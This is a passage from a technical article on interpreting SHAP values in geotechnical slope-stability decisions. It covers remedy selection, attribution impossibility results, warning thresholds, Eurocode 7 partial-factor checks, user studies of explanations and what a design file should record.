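Another strength test would reduce the uncertainty more than another piezometer would, although water has the largest SHAP value. However, a cohesion of 9 kPa would raise FS only to 0.946, so testing cohesion alone is unlikely to change the conclusion that the slope needs work, though it could change how much work is needed.

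Researchers also use SHAP to decide which inputs to drop from a model. Tosan and colleagues report that a study of gully erosion after wildfires cut its inputs from 21 to eight. The AUC fell only from 0.989 to 0.973, but this means that the share of pairs the model ranked wrongly rose from 1.1% to 2.7%. That increase may be acceptable for a map, but engineers elsewhere may still need to measure the other 13 inputs. Some of these may rank low only because they vary little in the study area or overlap with an input that was kept.

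### Choosing a remedy

Slope angle received no credit in the worked example because the reference slope was equally steep. An engineer who ranked remedies by SHAP value would therefore drain the slope and leave its shape alone. The long-slope formula gives a different picture, assuming that the slip surface stays 3 m deep and that ru stays at 0.3 unless drains lower it:

| Remedy | SHAP value of the input | New FS | Gain |
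|---|---|---|---|
| Drain to ru = 0.1 | −0.443 | 1.098 | 0.267 |
| Drain completely | −0.443 | 1.231 | 0.400 |
| Flatten from 30° to 25° | 0 | 1.047 | 0.216 |
| Flatten to 21.8° (2.5 horizontal to 1 vertical) | 0 | 1.231 | 0.400 |
| Drain to ru = 0.1 and flatten to 25° | | 1.348 | 0.518 |

Draining the slope gains at most 0.400, less than the 0.443 that SHAP attributes to water, because the SHAP value also averages in the larger loss that water would cause in the stronger reference soil. Flattening the face to 21.8° gains as much as removing all the water. Partial drainage and partial flattening together gain 0.518, more than the sum of their separate gains (0.483), because drainage restores more friction on a flatter slope. Piles, anchors and a toe berm are not model inputs, so they have no SHAP values to compare.

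Two models can give the same SHAP values for a slope but predict very different effects from the same remedy. With one reference slope, the SHAP calculation uses ru only at 0 and 0.3. A tree ensemble could agree with the formula at both values but have its only ru threshold at 0.05. Its SHAP values would be identical to the formula's, including the −0.443 for water. Yet draining the slope to ru = 0.1 would raise FS by 0.267 in the formula and leave it unchanged in the ensemble.

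Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, if the class of possible models is flexible enough, a user who knows only the SHAP attributions cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing about whether raising an input will raise the output, or change it at all. The same holds for any other method whose attributions add up to the prediction minus the base value and which, in a model without interactions, treats each input on its own.

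This is a worst-case result, and it does not apply to linear models. If a model is constrained to be monotone in an input, the direction of that input's effect is also known in advance. As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and rerunning the model for as many values as are needed to answer the question.

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, a 2022 paper, proves that for some models no attribution method can both point every user towards a change that achieves the desired result and vary smoothly with the inputs. The difficulty arises, for example, when a user could achieve the result by moving an input either up or down. Drainage is simpler, since a lower ru never makes a slope less stable.

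Rerunning the model shows how its prediction changes, which may differ from how the slope would respond. A model trained on field records may predict that wet slopes are unstable partly because the wet slopes in those records are also clay, and drainage would not change the soil type. A remedy can also change several inputs at once, as when excavation alters both the slope angle and the flow of water. The final comparison should therefore use a stability solver and include every property that the work would change.

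Tosan and colleagues also argue that acting on a factor that is only correlated with failure is largely futile. They consider before-and-after comparisons more informative, and cite a flood study in which the main driver of downstream flooding changed from upstream runoff to local rain after the Three Gorges Dam was built. Other conditions can change over the same years, so such a comparison does not prove the cause either. For a single slope, piezometer readings before and after drainage would directly show how much the drains lowered the water pressure.

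### Setting warning thresholds

Some landslide studies in the review by Tosan and colleagues take alarm levels from SHAP analyses, including daily rainfall above 5 mm and a reservoir level of about 145 m. Risk does not necessarily rise sharply at the point where a variable's SHAP value crosses zero, and even a point where risk does rise sharply is not enough by itself to set an alarm level.

An alarm is worthwhile when the probability of failure times the loss the alarm would prevent is greater than the cost of raising it. If closing a road costs £10,000 and would prevent a loss of £2 million, closure is worthwhile when the probability of failure is above 0.5%. SHAP values don't account for either amount. The owner also needs to know how many false alarms and missed failures occur on events outside the model's training data. In a wet climate, an alarm triggered by 5 mm of rain alone could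 go off on dozens of days a year.

For a known slope, a calculation gives more useful levels. After drainage to ru = 0.1 and flattening to 25°, the example slope's FS would fall to 1.25 if ru rose to 0.165, and to 1.00 if ru rose to 0.33. These ru values correspond to water pressures of about 10 and 20 kPa on the slip surface. An engineer could investigate the drains at 10 kPa and close the road well before 20 kPa.

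### Justifying a design to a reviewer

A reviewer has to establish that a design meets the applicable code. In Europe, the code for geotechnical design is Eurocode 7, whose second generation began to appear in 2024. *2nde Generation of Eurocode 7* (Burlon, 2026) lists calculation with partial factors or another reliability-based method, prescriptive rules, testing, and the Observational Method (which relies on monitoring) as the ways a designer can verify a structure, and a SHAP chart is not one of them.

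Partial factors reduce the strengths or increase the loads before the calculation. For checks that factor soil strength, Burlon gives 1.25 for both cohesion and tanφ, before any adjustment for the consequences of failure, though each country may set its own value. In the long-slope formula, dividing cohesion and tanφ by 1.25 also divides FS by 1.25. With no traffic load, the fully drained slope then has an FS of 0.985 and fails the check, although a SHAP chart with a long bar for water would have supported that option. The slope with partial drainage and a 25° face has an FS of 1.079 and passes.

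The scope statement of CEN's *EN 1997-1:2024* (2024), the first part of the new code, covers general rules for design and verification and does not mention machine learning. Part 2, CEN's *EN 1997-2:2024* (2024), covers planning ground investigations and deriving ground properties, so its requirements matter for the inputs to any model.

Burlon expects that within a few years artificial intelligence (AI) will propose values for ground properties and first drafts of designs. He thinks the designer will still guarantee the chosen values, and that AI will probably serve only to identify designs that conflict with comparable experience. This is his opinion, not the official position of the Eurocode committee.

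No widely recognised standard exists for assessing or assuring data-driven geotechnical applications, according to *TC309 Machine Learning*, the page of the machine-learning committee of the International Society for Soil Mechanics and Geotechnical Engineering (ISSMGE). One of the committee's task forces aims to fill that gap, and another plans to suggest best practices for design, with special attention to interpretable models. A 2024 report on a dialogue between ISSMGE and ASCE committees recommends inviting regulators to future meetings and exploring data-driven approaches in design codes. None of these plans or recommendations gives a reviewer a rule for accepting or rejecting a SHAP explanation.

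### Supporters and sceptics

The Norwegian Geotechnical Institute (NGI) uses explanations to check its models. NGI's *Explainable, Trustworthy, and Reproducible AI* describes SHAP values and partial dependence plots as ways to ensure that predictions agree with geotechnical knowledge. Its example is a model that predicts rock type and rock quality from drilling data. According to the caption, intuitive relationships make models more trustworthy.

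This check is more reliable when it finds a problem than when it finds none. An implausible effect gives the engineer something to investigate, as the effect of stronger shaking did in Christchurch. But a prediction can be wrong even when its chart looks plausible, as it was for the site with deep groundwater.

Tosan and colleagues put more weight on agreement. They describe a study of bridge scour, the erosion of soil around foundations, in which the model and 26 field engineers all ranked the same risk factor as most important. They consider this far more convincing than any statistical metric alone. However, agreement on the top factor is weak evidence about the other factors or the prediction for a particular bridge, and the engineers' knowledge and the model's data may have the same gaps.

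The same review also gives some of the strongest reasons for caution. In one landslide study, two accurate models learned opposite effects of relief, the difference in height across the terrain. In another, changing the mapping unit swapped the ranks of elevation and slope. Tosan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several models and reporting the uncertainty of the explanations. The same advice applies to the thresholds they present elsewhere as ready for use in warning systems.

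Sheil, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence transformations in geotechnics*, a position paper by researchers mostly at British universities, include SHAP among the ways to make models easier to interpret. They want engineers to compare AI results continually with established methods. They also list situations where conventional methods may still be preferable, including:

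- decisions governed by codes or formulas with proven safety margins
- projects with too little data, or data too varied, to validate a model
- regulatory submissions that must trace every parameter
- predictions far outside the training data without physical constraints

Many slope designs meet at least one of these conditions, so SHAP has a larger role in screening and in checking surrogate models than in final design, where the engineer can usually run a solver.

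### Whether people decide better with SHAP

No published experiment appears to compare the decisions of geotechnical engineers with and without SHAP plots. The bridge study compared opinions about risk factors, not decisions. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in construction engineering and management*, Naghdi, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 articles and named limited human evaluation as one of the field's main problems.

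The closest large test comes from fraud detection and similar tasks. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Participants saw some cases with one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation and others with none, and the order of these conditions was random. No kind of explanation improved their performance, but explanations consistently made them more confident. If engineers respond the same way, a SHAP plot could make them less inclined to run the solver.

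Other studies suggest similar risks. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) compared SHAP explanations with the model's confidence score alone and suggested that SHAP by itself may add little. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), people who estimated sale prices tended to stay closer to the model's estimate when they saw SHAP alone. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that many participants spent little time on the explanation. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports evidence that showing SHAP to counsellors could let their own assumptions influence their decisions.

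Other results are more favourable. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments and found that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts. They helped little in judging whether a text was positive or negative, where they told people little they didn't already know. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites some studies in which explanations increased reliance on AI whether or not the AI was right, and others in which they reduced overreliance. A SHAP plot may therefore be most useful when it reveals something the engineer did not know, such as the use of distance to the wrong river in the Christchurch data.

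The way an explanation is presented can also affect the decision. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) reports that experts skipped the detailed attributions and looked for the recommendation. The revised explanations left out the raw SHAP values and began with a one-sentence recommendation. That is reasonable when an optimiser has already calculated the action. A slope classifier does not calculate one, so a reader can easily mistake a summary such as "water: −0.443" for advice to install drains.

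A desk study could test whether SHAP helps engineers choose slope remedies. *Evaluation structures for machine learning models in geotechnical engineering* (2024) proposes four phases of evaluation, modelled on drug trials: tests on data, comparison with engineers, randomised trials in practice, and monitoring after adoption. The paper describes the third phase as practically impossible in geotechnics, but a desk study would fit the second. Engineers could choose remedies for past slopes after seeing the prediction alone, the prediction with SHAP, or the prediction with recalculated values of FS. The slopes should include some that the model predicts incorrectly, and the choices could be scored with a solver.

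### What the design file should record

Sheil and colleagues recommend model cards, which document a model's development, performance, intended use and version history. NGI stresses version control and data management for the same reason, so that others can repeat the work. A design file needs these records and the link from the prediction to the decision. For the slope in the worked example, it could contain:

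| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Drain to ru = 0.1 and flatten to 25°; name of the responsible engineer |
| Role of the model | Flagged the slope for analysis; not used to verify the design |
| Model and data | Version, training table, and whether each input lies within the training range |
| Prediction | FS of 0.831, with the model's error on similar slopes it had not seen |
| Inputs | Source of each value, and which values are estimates |
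| Explanation | ru −0.443, c −0.231, φ −0.170, relative to a dry slope with c = 12 kPa and φ = 35°; settings as in the reporting checklist given earlier |
| Checks | Direction of each effect, stability across models, and any conflict with soil mechanics |
| Options recalculated | Full drainage 1.231; 25° face 1.047; partial drainage with a 25° face 1.348 |
| Code check | 1.079 after dividing the strengths by 1.25 |
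| Monitoring | Investigate the drains at 10 kPa on the slip surface; close the road well before 20 kPa |

The engineer should keep the solver files with the table, because the long-slope formula gives only a first estimate for a real slope. If the engineer overruled the model, the file should also include the reason and, later, what happened to the slope. Sheil and colleagues note that published geotechnical AI studies rarely report failures, and records like these would provide some examples.
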